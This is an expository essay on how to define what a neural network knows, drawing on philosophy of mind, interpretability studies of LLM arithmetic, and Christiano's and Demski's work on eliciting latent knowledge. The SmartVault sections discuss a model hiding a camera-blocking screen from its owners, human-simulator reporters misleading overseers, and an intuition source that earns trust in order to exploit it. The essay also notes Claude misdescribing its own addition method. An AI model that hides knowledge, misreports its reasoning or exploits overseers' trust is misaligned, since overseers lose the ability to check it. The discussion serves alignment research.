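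Davies therefore added a test of revision, which asks whether a speaker who discovers that "a" in one sentence refers to Jack and not to John also changes their understanding of the other nine. Unlike a blocked supply of nutrients, a revision involves what the cells contain. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that this is enough, because a similar story about purely causal connections might also reproduce the pattern of revision. It concludes that tacit knowledge isn't knowledge of any kind, since it has no connection to the speaker's reasons or concepts. That may be right about the word "knowledge", but the two speakers still differ in a way that matters for predicting what they will do after an injury or a lesson.

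Researchers can run the same tests on a neural network by disabling, or ablating, a component and checking which abilities fail together. The problem of Davies's nutrients arises in practice here, because the same neurons often take part in unrelated tasks, and the network may lose two facts together only because they share neurons. An ability may also survive the loss of a component it normally uses because other components take over.

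Researchers can get a second source of evidence by training a network on one new or corrected example and seeing what else changes. In the reversal curse, for example, training GPT-3 to name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* did not teach it what that composer had written, so for these facts the model behaved like the speaker with separate dispositions. A similar test could help settle how GPT-3.5 stored the identity of City 50337. If researchers taught the model something new about Paris and its answers about City 50337 changed to match, this would suggest that the model uses the same information for both names.

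### Many propositions in the same weights

For Evans's language, it is at least clear what a separate disposition for each sentence would be, but some neural networks may store many facts without having anything separate for each one. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that people have no beliefs if such networks turn out to be the right model of human memory, but they take no position on whether the networks are.

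The argument by Ramsey and colleagues depends on their claim that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states that have meanings and cause other beliefs and behaviour. They call these assumptions propositional modularity. For example, it makes sense to suppose that Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

It also makes sense to ask which of several beliefs someone used to reach a conclusion. In another of their examples, a butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and everyday psychology assumes that there is usually a fact about which he used.

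Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to judge 16 sentences such as "dogs have fur". It had 16 input units, four middle units and one output unit. The output was near 1 for true sentences and near 0 for false ones. Every judgment depended on many of the same weights. When they trained another network on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs", its weights differed throughout from those of the first. They concluded that no part of either network was the belief that dogs have fur. They also thought it made no sense to ask whether that belief played a role when the network judged some other sentence.

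One reply is that beliefs could exist even if everyday psychology is wrong about them. Ramsey and colleagues accept that a theory can be wrong about things that exist. Ptolemy was badly mistaken about the planets, but nobody concludes that the planets he spoke of don't exist. Scientists abandoned caloric, a fluid once thought to be heat, because nothing in the new theory was similar enough to it. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would be abandoned too, though they admit that nothing precisely measures how different two theories' objects must be. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares beliefs to tables and chairs, which still exist even if a scientific theory doesn't include middle-sized objects.

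Schwitzgebel could reply more simply that if a belief is a pattern of dispositions, it doesn't require a separate item in the head, so a network without such items could still have beliefs. But this makes it harder to answer the question about Clouseau. He has the full pattern for believing that the hotel is closed and the full pattern for believing that the train no longer runs, and we can't tell from either pattern which belief led him to his conclusion.

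Another reply is that a network's separate beliefs are in its activations. Ramsey and colleagues objected that activations come and go, while Henry's belief about the keys is supposed to last through his nap. Their objection has force for stored beliefs, but later evidence from language models is against them on occurrent ones. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin, they could tell that it had used both an intermediate step, Texas, and a shortcut. Ramsey and colleagues thought this kind of answer would be unavailable for Clouseau.

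Even stored facts that share weights may still be separate from one another. In everyday psychology, we assume that Henry can lose one belief and keep the others, but we don't assume anything about where in his head the belief is. If engineers could remove one fact from a network and leave the rest intact, the fact would be separate in the relevant way, even if the removal changed every weight a little. The small network is therefore a good reason to doubt that stored beliefs have specific locations, but weaker evidence that they don't exist.

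### How language models do arithmetic

Ramsey and colleagues worked with facts about animals, which have to be learned one at a time. Arithmetic is different because a short procedure covers every case, and a network could in principle learn that procedure and use it for every problem.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such a procedure in four language models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers small enough for each model to read as single tokens. For Llama 3 8B, the limit is 1,000, which still allows 501,501 possible additions, far too many for the model to have learned each one separately from its training text.

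The researchers first located the components of Llama 3 8B that matter for arithmetic. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced a single component's activation with its activation on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They counted the component as important if this made the correct answer less likely or the other prompt's answer more likely. They then checked the components they had found by replacing the activations of all the others with averages. On problems the model normally got right, the remaining components preserved 96% of its performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the correct answer.

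Probes could read the answer to an arithmetic problem accurately only from layer 16 onwards, so Nikankin and colleagues concentrated on the second half of the network. When active, a neuron there makes certain outputs more or less likely, either directly or through later layers. About 200 of the neurons in each layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to do arithmetic. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation.

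Many of these neurons follow narrow rules. One neuron is active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of every number in that range. Others respond to a property of one number, such as whether it is even, and pass this on to later layers. Each rule gives the right answer only a little support, and it supports many wrong answers too. If one neuron promotes answers from 150 to 180 and another promotes answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 get support from both. A third neuron that promotes answers below 165 would then put 158 ahead. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule.

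To test whether the model relies on these rules, the researchers disabled all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. For individual problems, they also worked out from the numbers alone which rules should apply, then disabled neurons from several of those rules at once. This lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

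Llama 3 8B is unlike either of the speakers in Evans's test. Sums that share a property get worse together, so the model's sums are not independent of one another. But there is no small set of parts that every sum needs in full. Removing one rule takes away some of the support for an answer, and the remaining rules are often enough for the model to get it right.

Nikankin and colleagues found that the rules were present early in Pythia's training. They examined saved copies of the model from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to the end of training at step 143,000. In every copy, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They found no sign that Pythia had first used another method and then replaced it. On average, the rules that lasted to the end of training accounted for 79% of what all the rules contributed at each earlier stage.

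On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems Llama got wrong than to those it got right, so a shortage of heuristics does not explain its mistakes. Total support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong, because neurons sometimes failed to respond when they should have or added too little support for it. These errors are quite different from those a person makes by forgetting to carry a digit.

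These results have two limits. The researchers chose the types of rule and counted a neuron as following one if its activity overlapped enough with the rule's predictions, so some neurons may be doing something more systematic than the rule they were matched to. The models also read a number such as 226 as one token, whereas the schoolbook method works on digits. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads each digit separately might work differently.

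Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division of labour when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network uses approximate values to estimate a sum near 92. A parallel path handles the last digits. It includes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which strengthens features for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model outputs 95. The last-digit feature was also active in lists of references, where the model had to predict the year a journal volume appeared.

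When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The trace did not show the model using this method. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn to add within a forward pass in whatever way worked.

### A network that learned one procedure

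Neural networks can also learn a general procedure. Nanda and colleagues (2023), cited by Nikankin and colleagues, trained a one-layer transformer on addition that wraps around at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. In this arithmetic, 100 + 20 is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised those pairs and, much later in training, began to get the others right as well.

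Nanda and colleagues worked out how. The network turns each number into a position on a circle. For a fixed whole number k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113. It then combines the two positions with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

This gives it the position of a + b on the circle. A full turn of the circle leads back to the same place, so 120 and 7 have the same position and the network needs no separate step for the wrapping. The network then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The cosine is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise. The network does this for several values of k and adds up the scores.

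Even this network somewhat resembles a bag of heuristics. With only one value of k, some wrong answers would get nearly as much support as the right one, so several values are needed to distinguish it clearly. But every part of the network's calculation applies the same identities to every pair of numbers, whereas in Llama 3 8B, a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with 20 + 30.

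Large language models may have a procedure like this one. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that several models, including GPT-J, represent numbers on a helix and add them in much the same way as the small network. Nikankin and colleagues had considered earlier evidence for circular representations of numbers and judged them to be only part of a more complicated mechanism. Both accounts could be partly right, since a neuron that responds to even numbers could be responding to a number's position on a circle. There is good evidence that the narrow rules exist, but weaker evidence that nothing more general lies behind them.

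### Knowing the sums and knowing how addition works

If a language model used only heuristics to add and always got the right answer, one could say that it knows how addition works, that it knows only the sums, or that it knows neither.

The last option is the hardest to defend. A model that reliably answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59 can use that answer in a recipe or a budget, and it can reject 94 if someone suggests it. By Audi's standards, it was ready to form the belief that the sum is 95, even if it didn't already hold it. How it reached the answer doesn't seem to matter much. People also estimate the size of a sum and check its last digit, and we still say they know the answer.

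Whether the model knows how addition works depends on what we mean by "how addition works". Claude 3.5 Haiku can state the schoolbook method, and a model can follow that method by writing out the steps in a chain of thought. Haiku can presumably also explain the method to a child or spot a mistake in someone else's working. This information is available for many purposes, as Evans required of a belief. There is therefore a good case that the model knows the schoolbook method, although it didn't use it to get 95.

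The rules that the model did use produce the answer, but its explanation doesn't mention them, and there is no evidence that it can reason from them. They are closer to a speaker's grasp of grammar. If they count as tacit knowledge, they are knowledge of many facts about ranges, remainders and last digits, none of which is the general rule for addition.

The small clock network shows that having a general procedure wouldn't settle the question either. It has one method that works for all 12,769 pairs, and by Evans's test there is a stronger case for calling this tacit knowledge than for anything in Llama. But the network can only use the method to add. It can't represent the claim that addition wraps around at 113, let alone explain or doubt it. A system can therefore use a general rule without having any belief about it. It can also have a correct belief about a rule that plays no part in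 its answers.

The difference matters to users when the model faces unfamiliar problems. A correct general procedure works on numbers nobody has tried, but a collection of narrow rules may fail where no rule applies or where the rules that do apply support the right answer too weakly. Neither a perfect score on familiar sums nor the model's own account of its method can show which of the two it uses.

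### Intuitions with no support but their record

An overseer who distrusts a model's rules for arithmetic can check the answer another way, but many judgments can't be checked like that. Paul Christiano's examples are a person's feelings that Alice doesn't like them, that some code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is more stable than another. If asked to justify such a feeling, the person may have little to say except that it belongs to a large group of intuitions that they built up over many years and that have usually been right.

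A physicist, too, may have no better reason to accept a theory than that it has predicted experiments correctly so far. Christiano worries less about scientific hypotheses because they are usually very simple, and people can state them and work out what they imply. A judgment that emerges from thousands of narrow rules cannot be stated briefly. Even a complete list of rules like "raise the probability of answers between 150 and 180" would not be an argument that the judgment is correct, since most of them are there only because they helped in training.

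If a model's judgment is of this kind, the reasons an overseer asks for don't exist. The model may still produce a fluent explanation, as Claude did for 36 + 59, and the explanation may even be sound reasoning. An overseer can examine an argument, though it may have a flaw that nobody finds, but can check an intuition only by how often similar judgments were right in the past. This is easy for towers of cards, because anyone can see whether they fall, but impossible for thefts from the vault that no one ever discovers.

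## Definitions based on what the model's behaviour depends on

Paul Christiano defines what a model knows by which facts its success depends on. If a model is usually right about which towers of cards will fall, its answers must depend on something about the towers, even if nobody can say what. The definition applies whether the model stores a fact in one place, spreads it over thousands of heuristics or works it out on the spot.

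### Seven signs of a clear case

Christiano and colleagues list their informal criteria for clear cases of knowledge in an appendix called "What does 'knowledge' mean?" Several of these involve the AI's loss, a number that measures how bad its outputs are and that training reduces. The SmartVault predictor's loss is high if its forecast video differs from what the camera later shows.

Suppose a plan puts a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera at noon, and a thief takes the diamond a minute later. The predictor correctly forecasts a video in which the diamond never moves. The owners ask whether anything is blocking the camera, and the reporter answers "no". This would be a clear case of hidden knowledge if it had the following features:

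1. The question is plainly about something in the real world, here the screen.
2. The reporter's answer and the better answer are very different.
3. The screen has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
4. The AI understands how people talk about such things. It would answer correctly where people could find out the truth themselves, if that lowered its loss.
5. The best output depends on the screen. Without one, a very different forecast would have the lower loss.
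6. Some feature of the AI's computation varies reliably with the presence of a screen, and this correlation causes the AI to achieve a lower loss.
7. The same feature helps on this particular input. The forecast does much better in the real world than it would if there were no screen and the camera showed an empty pedestal.

The seventh criterion adds to the sixth because a feature can be useful on average and still fail on a particular video. A predictor that recognises most screens by their edges might miss one without visible edges.

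Christiano and colleagues say that an example may lack one of these seven features and still involve knowledge. An example with all seven is compelling evidence against a training method, though they allow that people could still doubt that the model really knew, and someone would then have to argue the point.

The first criterion sets aside questions that have no clear meaning. People once blamed influenza on miasma, or bad air. Suppose someone with that belief asks an AI that knows about viruses whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests caught flu. Christiano and colleagues think that, intuitively, the AI should say yes, because something real causes the pattern of illness that the person attributes to miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, it should say no. But they wouldn't reject a training method over a wrong answer about miasma, because the person's idea of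 it is too vague to determine the right answer. They are stricter about whether a chair is the same one that was there a minute ago. An AI might represent the room as constantly changing physical fields, without representing the chair as an object, but if someone has swapped the chair for a copy, it is plainly wrong to say that nothing happened to it.

### The use-based definition

Christiano gave a shorter version in a reply to the alignment researcher Abram Demski, saying that a model knows the value of X only when it behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss.

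The words "in order to" exclude dependence that doesn't help the model. If a language model writes slightly longer answers to questions that contain a comma, its behaviour depends on the comma, but this gives it no advantage. The definition also doesn't require that the model can report what its behaviour depends on. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it used their last digits, so by this definition it knew those digits, even though it described a different method when asked.

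The definition may usefully limit how much a reporter has to do. If the predictor knew everything that could be derived from its state, there would be no limit to the calculations an honest reporter might need. Christiano hopes that if only the facts the predictor uses count, the reporter need not be more complex than the predictor, apart from an extra amount that depends on how people think. If the reporter were 0.1% as complex as the predictor, for example, it would grow without limit as predictors grew, but anyone with the resources to train the predictor could probably train the reporter as well.

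Christiano acknowledges that the definition isn't precise and says he would love to fix this. But he thinks border cases can wait until some method works in every obvious case. Researchers will have made a lot of progress by then, and he suspects that progress will also remove most of the ambiguity.

Someone who wants to prove that no method can work has to describe something the model knows and show that no reporter could get it out. Christiano says that such arguments very often use cases where it is unclear whether the model has the knowledge. For example, someone could argue that a model holding a 2,048-bit number knows its prime factors, that no reporter with a feasible amount of compute could state them, and that the problem is therefore unsolvable. A defender can deny that the model knew the factors. Researchers are still publishing arguments of this general kind, such as *The Impossibility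 of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, and each one depends on its definition of knowledge.

Demski looked for a definition anyway, because he thought a good one might lead fairly directly to a method. Christiano agreed that this was a good reason to try.

### Facts the model represents but doesn't use

The researchers who picture knowledge as a net of questions object that the use-based definition leaves out too much. Once the screen is in front of the camera, nothing behind it affects the video. The predictor may represent the thief taking the diamond, but its forecast would be the same without the theft. By this definition, the predictor knows about the screen but not the theft. Yet the purpose of adding a reporter was to learn things that the forecast doesn't show.

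To decide whether to accept a plan, the owners may only need to know whether it puts a screen in front of the camera. If it does, they can reject the plan without finding out what happens to the diamond. Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* quotes the researcher John Wentworth, who concentrates on whether there is a screen because he thinks answering people's questions in general is much harder. But this doesn't help owners who want to know where their diamond went.

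The definition is also unclear about when a fact has to make a difference. Suppose some training videos show a screen going up and later coming down. A predictor that tracks what happens behind screens will do better on those videos, so training favours tracking the thief even when this particular screen will stay up. The predictor knows about the theft if X only has to matter to the loss in general, but not if X has to matter on this input, as in the seventh criterion. The broader reading seems better, because people don't stop knowing where their keys are on days they don't need them.

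Unused information occurs in practice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a finding that neural networks can encode linguistic properties they don't need for their training task. It also cites research on human vision in which scientists could read an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

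*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count the objects in an image. These models divide the image into pieces and compute activations for each piece. In the last layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the activations for pieces that showed objects, but replacing those activations did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the same pieces could change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. So a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably show whether the model uses the activations being probed.

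These models used the count, since their task was to report it. The activations in the last layer held an unused copy, but the count mattered elsewhere in the models, so they would still know it under the use-based definition. That definition is more likely to wrongly exclude linguistic properties that play no part in a network's task.

*Use and usability* (2026) discusses an alternative definition, which counts information as represented if later parts of the system could use it in its current form, whether or not they do. Researchers often test for this with a linear decoder, a probe that only multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. The test may be too strict, because single neurons can perform more complicated computations. It may also be too lenient, because a real neuron usually connects to only a few others and may not be able to combine the same activations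 as the decoder. This definition would include the thief behind the screen if the predictor holds that information in a usable form. However, it requires deciding how much decoding to allow, which the use-based definition avoids.

### Heuristics that lower the loss

The same critics object that the use-based definition could also credit a model with too much knowledge, because a model may lower its loss through heuristics, assumptions or educated guesses. Suppose the guard usually turns off the lights and goes home at six. A predictor that has learned to darken the video at six has a feature that usually varies with whether the guard has gone home, and this correlation lowers its loss. But the predictor may represent only the time and nothing about the guard.

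The sixth criterion helps by requiring the correlation to be robust. A researcher could test this predictor on evenings when the guard works late and find that it still darkens the video, because its forecast depends on the clock and not on the guard. But a predictor that recognises the departing guard by his coat would fail if a colleague borrowed the coat, and many people would say that it normally knows when the guard leaves. It is a matter of judgment how often a feature may fail before the model no longer counts as knowing.

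Some philosophers add a condition that a feature must be able to misrepresent the fact. Herrmann and Levinstein attribute this condition to Harding (2023), along with two others: the feature must carry information about the fact, and the system must use it in the right way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) illustrates them with a small system that compares two faces. If both faces are smiling but someone forces the variable for the comparison to the wrong value, the system's output will be wrong too. What the variable represents then depends on its role in producing correct outputs. This works well for a system with a known task and a few labelled variables, but it doesn't settle what the feature represents in the case of the darkening video. On the evening when the guard works late, the feature is wrong if it represents the guard's departure and right if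 it represents the time.

It is often unclear which fact helps a language model lower its loss. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* applies the philosophical view that what a state represents depends partly on what it was selected for. It argues that features of a model trained only to continue text represent which words and phrases tend to occur together, and that further training redirects them towards what people believe. Suppose almost every text gives the wrong date for a battle. A model lowers its loss by predicting the wrong date, and knowing the right one would rarely help. By the use-based definition, the model knows what people write about the battle, and may know nothing else about it. Where texts are mostly accurate, tracking the facts themselves helps lower the loss. The argument is therefore strongest for subjects people are wrong about, which are also the subjects on which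 an overseer would most like an independent opinion.

### Supposing that a fact were different

Applying the use-based definition requires judging what the model would have done if X had been different. This is easy enough for the screen, because a researcher can imagine or film a vault without one, but it is much harder for mathematics. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano imagines a program C for which C(113327) = 1. If the output "would have been" 0 had 113327 been composite, we might conclude that C knows that 113327 is prime. But 113327 is prime in every possible world, so we can't consider what C would output in a world where it is composite. Christiano says he isn't sure that the idea can be made precise.

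Testing the program on other numbers helps somewhat. If it outputs 0 for 113325, which is divisible by 5, then it doesn't always print 1. After thousands of correct results, it would be reasonable to trust the program. But these tests only show what it does with other numbers, not what it would have done if this number had been composite.

Even for physical facts, the phrase "if X had been different" has more than one meaning. Demski starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition of knowledge. Nozick says a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. Demski then imagines a predictor that sees someone push the first domino in a row. It knows that nothing will interfere, so it expects the last domino to fall. One way to imagine the last domino not falling is to suppose that someone reaches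 in and holds it up. The predictor would still expect it to fall, because it would have seen the same push. On this reading of Nozick's conditions, the predictor doesn't know that the last domino will fall, which is clearly wrong.

Demski prefers to use conditional probabilities. In most situations the predictor might face where the last domino stays up, either nobody pushed the first domino or something blocked the row, and the predictor would usually notice. Its belief is therefore closely correlated with the truth. That correlation is what matters to someone deciding whether to trust the predictor, provided that it continues to hold once the system is in use.

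Probabilities also partly handle the prime number example. About 17% of odd numbers near 113327 are prime, so someone who hasn't checked could start with that probability. If C is right 99% of the time about both primes and composites, an output of 1 raises the probability to about 95%. But this works only for an observer who doesn't already know the answer. An observer who knew all of mathematics would be certain that 113327 is prime before running the program, so they could learn nothing from its output. Demski's own proposal has this problem. The observer has to know enough mathematics to interpret the predictor but not so much that they add conclusions the predictor hasn't reached, and Demski doesn't know how to specify the right amount.

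### Counting every reasonable ascription

Before the SmartVault, Christiano tried a different approach that did not require choosing one definition of what a system believes. *Towards formalizing universality* describes a property called ascription universality. An overseer has this property if it is better informed than the system under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to the system.

Christiano gives several ways to ascribe beliefs to a program. Someone could ask it questions in a suitable code and take its answers as its beliefs. They could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it thinks a pawn is worth three tempi, or turns. Or they could assume that it is trying to look human and infer what it believes about human players. They could also examine how a program's behaviour depends on the world. If a program answers differently in Spanish and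 English, they could ascribe two sets of beliefs to it.

It is reasonable to ascribe a belief to a program if choosing which belief to ascribe doesn't require the hard work of finding the answer. A program that prints "yes" in reply to everything will print "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but someone who picks out that answer as knowledge is relying on the mathematicians who proved the theorem. A program that tests whether numbers are prime works out its answers, so it is reasonable to ascribe knowledge of them to it. Christiano also accepts ascriptions of arbitrary beliefs, such as that an addition program has views about which sums please God, because an overseer can easily compete with beliefs that nobody has reason to think are accurate.

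No single overseer can be better informed than every computation, because some computations are always more complex than it is. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, written A[C], in which the overseer for a computation C has slightly more computing power than C. In the practical version, the overseer can also use C as a hint, for example by looking at a network's weights and activations throughout training. People find out what the overseer believes by asking it.

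"Better informed" can't mean more accurate on every question. If one person guesses that a coin will land heads and another says the chance is 50%, the guesser will be more accurate half the time, without knowing anything. Christiano instead asks whose beliefs an observer would trust. The overseer's beliefs dominate those ascribed to the system if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

The symbols have these meanings:

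- X is any quantity with a limited range, such as one that equals 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't.
- E is the observer's best estimate. For a quantity that is either 0 or 1, this is a probability.
- E₁ is the overseer's set of estimates, and E₁[X] is its estimate of X.
- E₂ is the set of estimates that someone has ascribed to the system.
- Φ(E₁, E₂) is some piece of information about the two sets of estimates. It has to be "nice", which roughly means simple to define and checkable from finitely many estimates.
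- The vertical bar means "given".

The equation has to hold for every X and every nice Φ. Suppose the observer learns that the overseer gives a 20% chance that the diamond is in the vault, while the system gives 90%. If the overseer's beliefs dominate, the observer should settle on 20%. An observer who moved to 60% because of the system's estimate would be treating that estimate as evidence the overseer had not taken into account.

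The condition depends on how the overseer reaches its answers. If one overseer works out an answer and another has the same answer built in as a lucky guess, an observer could reasonably trust only the first. The condition therefore includes some of what philosophers mean by justification, which Christiano says he has no idea how to define directly.

The overseer must know everything the observer knows, because the observer has to adopt the overseer's estimate. A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that the equation fails if X is a random number that only the observer knows. Christiano accepts this consequence and hopes for a better definition that doesn't depend on an observer. If the condition holds, the observer has no reason to expect the system to outwit the overseer, but the system could still do so by making a silly assumption that happens to be true.

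### A predictor found by search

Christiano uses a computation C to explain why an overseer shouldn't ignore reasoning just because it can't follow it. C takes a set of labelled images, searches through simple programs for one that predicts the labels well, and runs that program on a new image. Someone might ascribe to C the belief that the new image contains a certain curve, which usually appears in pictures of dogs. The program's success on past images is a reason to think this belief is accurate, so the overseer also has to know about the curve and anything else the program's heuristics imply about the image.

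This is easiest if the program reasons in a familiar way, such as by deducing answers from the assumption that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he lies, along with others like it. The overseer can follow the deductions and see that the assumptions would explain the known answers. By Bayes' rule, this makes the assumptions more probable, and the overseer can then use them to reach the program's other conclusions. If the program instead simulates a room containing Alice and Bob atom by atom, the overseer also needs a hypothesis that links the atoms to the two people before it can know what the simulation implies about them. Christiano hopes that finding the link won't be much harder than finding the simulation.

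He also describes a program that reasons in an unfamiliar way. It forecasts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a table of numbers, or matrix, called A. Each row stands for a claim that may be true or false, and the columns stand for the same claims in the same order. The entry A(i, j) is meant to be the probability that claims i and j are both true, so A(0, 0) is the probability of claim 0, that the market will rise. The entries have to obey rules such as these:

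- If the program is told that claim i is true, then A(i, j) = A(j, j), because claims i and j are both true exactly when j is.
- If claims i and j together imply claim k, then A(i, j) ≤ A(i, k), because i and k are both true whenever i and j are.
- The matrix must be positive semidefinite. This means that if you multiply each claim's value, 1 or 0, by any number you like and add up the results, the square of the total never has a negative expected value.

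Among the matrices that obey the rules, the program picks the one with the largest log determinant and reports A(0, 0).

In a tiny version, claim 1 is that the central bank has cut interest rates, and the program is told that this is true. Then A(1, 1) = 1. If p is the probability that the market will rise, A(0, 0), A(0, 1) and A(1, 0) all equal p. The determinant is p × 1 − p × p = p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. So the program, which has no information connecting rates to the market, forecasts a 50% chance of a rise. With thousands of claims and rules, its forecast could be far from 50%, and it would be hard to explain why.

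If such a program predicts the market well, its other entries probably also represent something true about the world. But the program doesn't label its rows. An overseer can easily learn that the forecasts are good, but it is harder to find out which claim each row stands for and whether to believe the other entries. Christiano suggests that the overseer search for a matching of rows to claims that explains both why the entries obey the rules and why the forecasts come true. Such a matching should be more probable than an explanation that treats the program's success as a separate coincidence. He calls this discussion speculative, and he has no formal theory of reasoning for it.

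An argument exists for why this method should tend to give accurate beliefs, but Christiano doesn't rely on the overseer finding it. The argument might be much longer than the program or harder to find, and many good methods may have no clean argument at all. An overseer would then have to trust those methods because of their record, as people trust their intuitions about Alice or towers of cards.

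Christiano allows the overseer to do this within limits. Suppose the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had intuitions about many theorems, and others proved some of them. The proofs support the claim that his intuitions are generally right, because this is a simpler explanation than that they are right only when someone can check. So it is reasonable to trust the unproved ones somewhat. The argument fails if the source of the intuitions says true things to gain trust and plans to exploit that trust later. The overseer would then need to know about the plan, which the record of correct statements doesn't reveal.

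You can know everything a model knows without fully understanding the model. Christiano's example is linear regression, which finds the straight-line formula that best fits some data. For example, the formula might predict a house price that rises by a fixed amount for each square metre and falls by a fixed amount for each year of age. He thinks linear regression probably knows nothing that you don't, even though running it is much easier than designing the formula by hand. This is plausible if "you" means someone who has the finished formula, because each number in it has a plain meaning. Before seeing the formula, that person might not have known how much each year of age lowers the price.

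### Whether ascription finds beliefs or assigns them

Another commenter objected that ascription amounts to "prescribing beliefs", since the same behaviour can fit many combinations of beliefs, goals and mistakes. A chess program that brings its queen out early might want to win and believe that this helps, or it might want to play like a beginner and believe that beginners do this. It might also want to win and know that the move doesn't help, but choose badly. An interpreter can't tell which is right from the moves alone without first assuming what kind of mistakes the program makes. The commenter had argued that the same problem arises in inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve it.

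Christiano replied to a similar worry that he doesn't assume there is any fact about what a system believes. The overseer has to be better informed than the chess program under each of these interpretations, so nobody needs to choose among them. This answers the objection for oversight, where the danger is that the overseer might miss something, but someone who wants to know what the program believes would still have a collection of interpretations and no way to choose.

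Christiano's definition also depends heavily on the word "reasonable", which he calls its biggest source of informality. Turning the diamond's coordinates into "inside the vault" takes very little work, so someone who ascribes that belief to the predictor adds almost nothing. Recovering the primes behind a 2,048-bit number would take an enormous amount of work, and someone who ascribed knowledge of them to the predictor would be doing all of that work themselves. But translating a large object in the Game of Life into human terms may take more computation than simulating a person, and the rule against doing the hard work doesn't settle whether the predictor already knew the answer.

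## Definitions based on what can be computed from the model

In a case like the Game of Life, the predictor could count as knowing the answer if getting the answer out of it takes less than a set amount of computation. A definition of this kind has to specify that limit. It also has to specify who does the computation, because the model, a program that reads the model and the people in charge could each do some of it.

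### Demski's three levels

Abram Demski distinguishes three definitions by how hard they would make the reporter's job.

On the most demanding definition, the predictor knows whatever correlates with its activity. If its activity reveals how someone has set up a row of dominoes, the reporter has to know how the dominoes will fall, even if the predictor never worked that out. The reporter has to do this computation itself, which could take an unlimited amount of computing, and it would end up knowing far more than the predictor. Demski doesn't think this is dangerous, since the owners only have to worry about things the predictor knows and they don't. But he takes it as a sign that people don't need to solve such a hard version of the problem.

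Under Demski's middle definition, you know something if a computationally close version of you could report it. Demski imagines a book that explains SuperSort, a fictional algorithm that sorts lists faster than any real one. An owner of the book who is asked to speed up a list-sorting program can look up SuperSort and use it, so in a practical sense they know how to write it. An owner with only an encrypted copy would have to try something else, so they don't know how to write SuperSort. Anyone with unlimited computation could recover the text from the encrypted copy, so a definition based on correlation would treat the two owners alike.

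The definition that demands the least of the reporter covers only what the predictor knows that it knows. Suppose Demski believed that water was made of tiny demons but made all the same predictions as a chemist. A close version of him could answer questions about hydrogen and oxygen, so he would know some chemistry on the middle definition, but he wouldn't know that he knew it. Demski suggests that a model can't deceive people unless it knows that a close version of itself could tell the truth. A model that knows this has already done much of the reporter's work by connecting its own calculations to the question. Demski hopes this would make an honest translation easier to find as well as easier to run, but he has no formal version of the idea.

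It might prevent deliberate deception, but a human simulator could still mislead the owners, because it needs no record of what the predictor knows.

### L-knowledge

Demski gives a provisional formula for the middle definition. It applies to a fact X that may be true or false, such as whether there is a screen in front of the camera. The model has L-knowledge of X in a particular situation if there is a program that meets these conditions:

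- It reads the model's execution trace, which is a full record of what the model computed in that situation.
- It outputs whether it can decide X. If it can, it also outputs whether X is true.
- It is right about X in every situation where it outputs that it can decide.
- It can decide X in this situation.
- If K is its length and T is its running time, K + log T < L.

Suppose a program is 6 bits long, which is shorter than any real program of this sort would be, and runs for 8 steps. With logarithms to base 2, log 8 is 3, so K + log T is 9. The inequality is strict, so L must be above 9. The program therefore shows that the model has 10-knowledge of X but not that it has 9-knowledge, though a shorter or faster program might show that.

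The definition lets the program abstain because a model can know a fact in some situations and not in others. If the lights fail one night, the model may have no information about the screen. If the program had to answer anyway, it would sometimes be wrong, and the model would then not count as knowing about the screen even in daylight.

The program has to be right in other situations too, because otherwise every fact would count as known. One very short program always outputs "true" and another always outputs "false", and in any single situation one of them is right.

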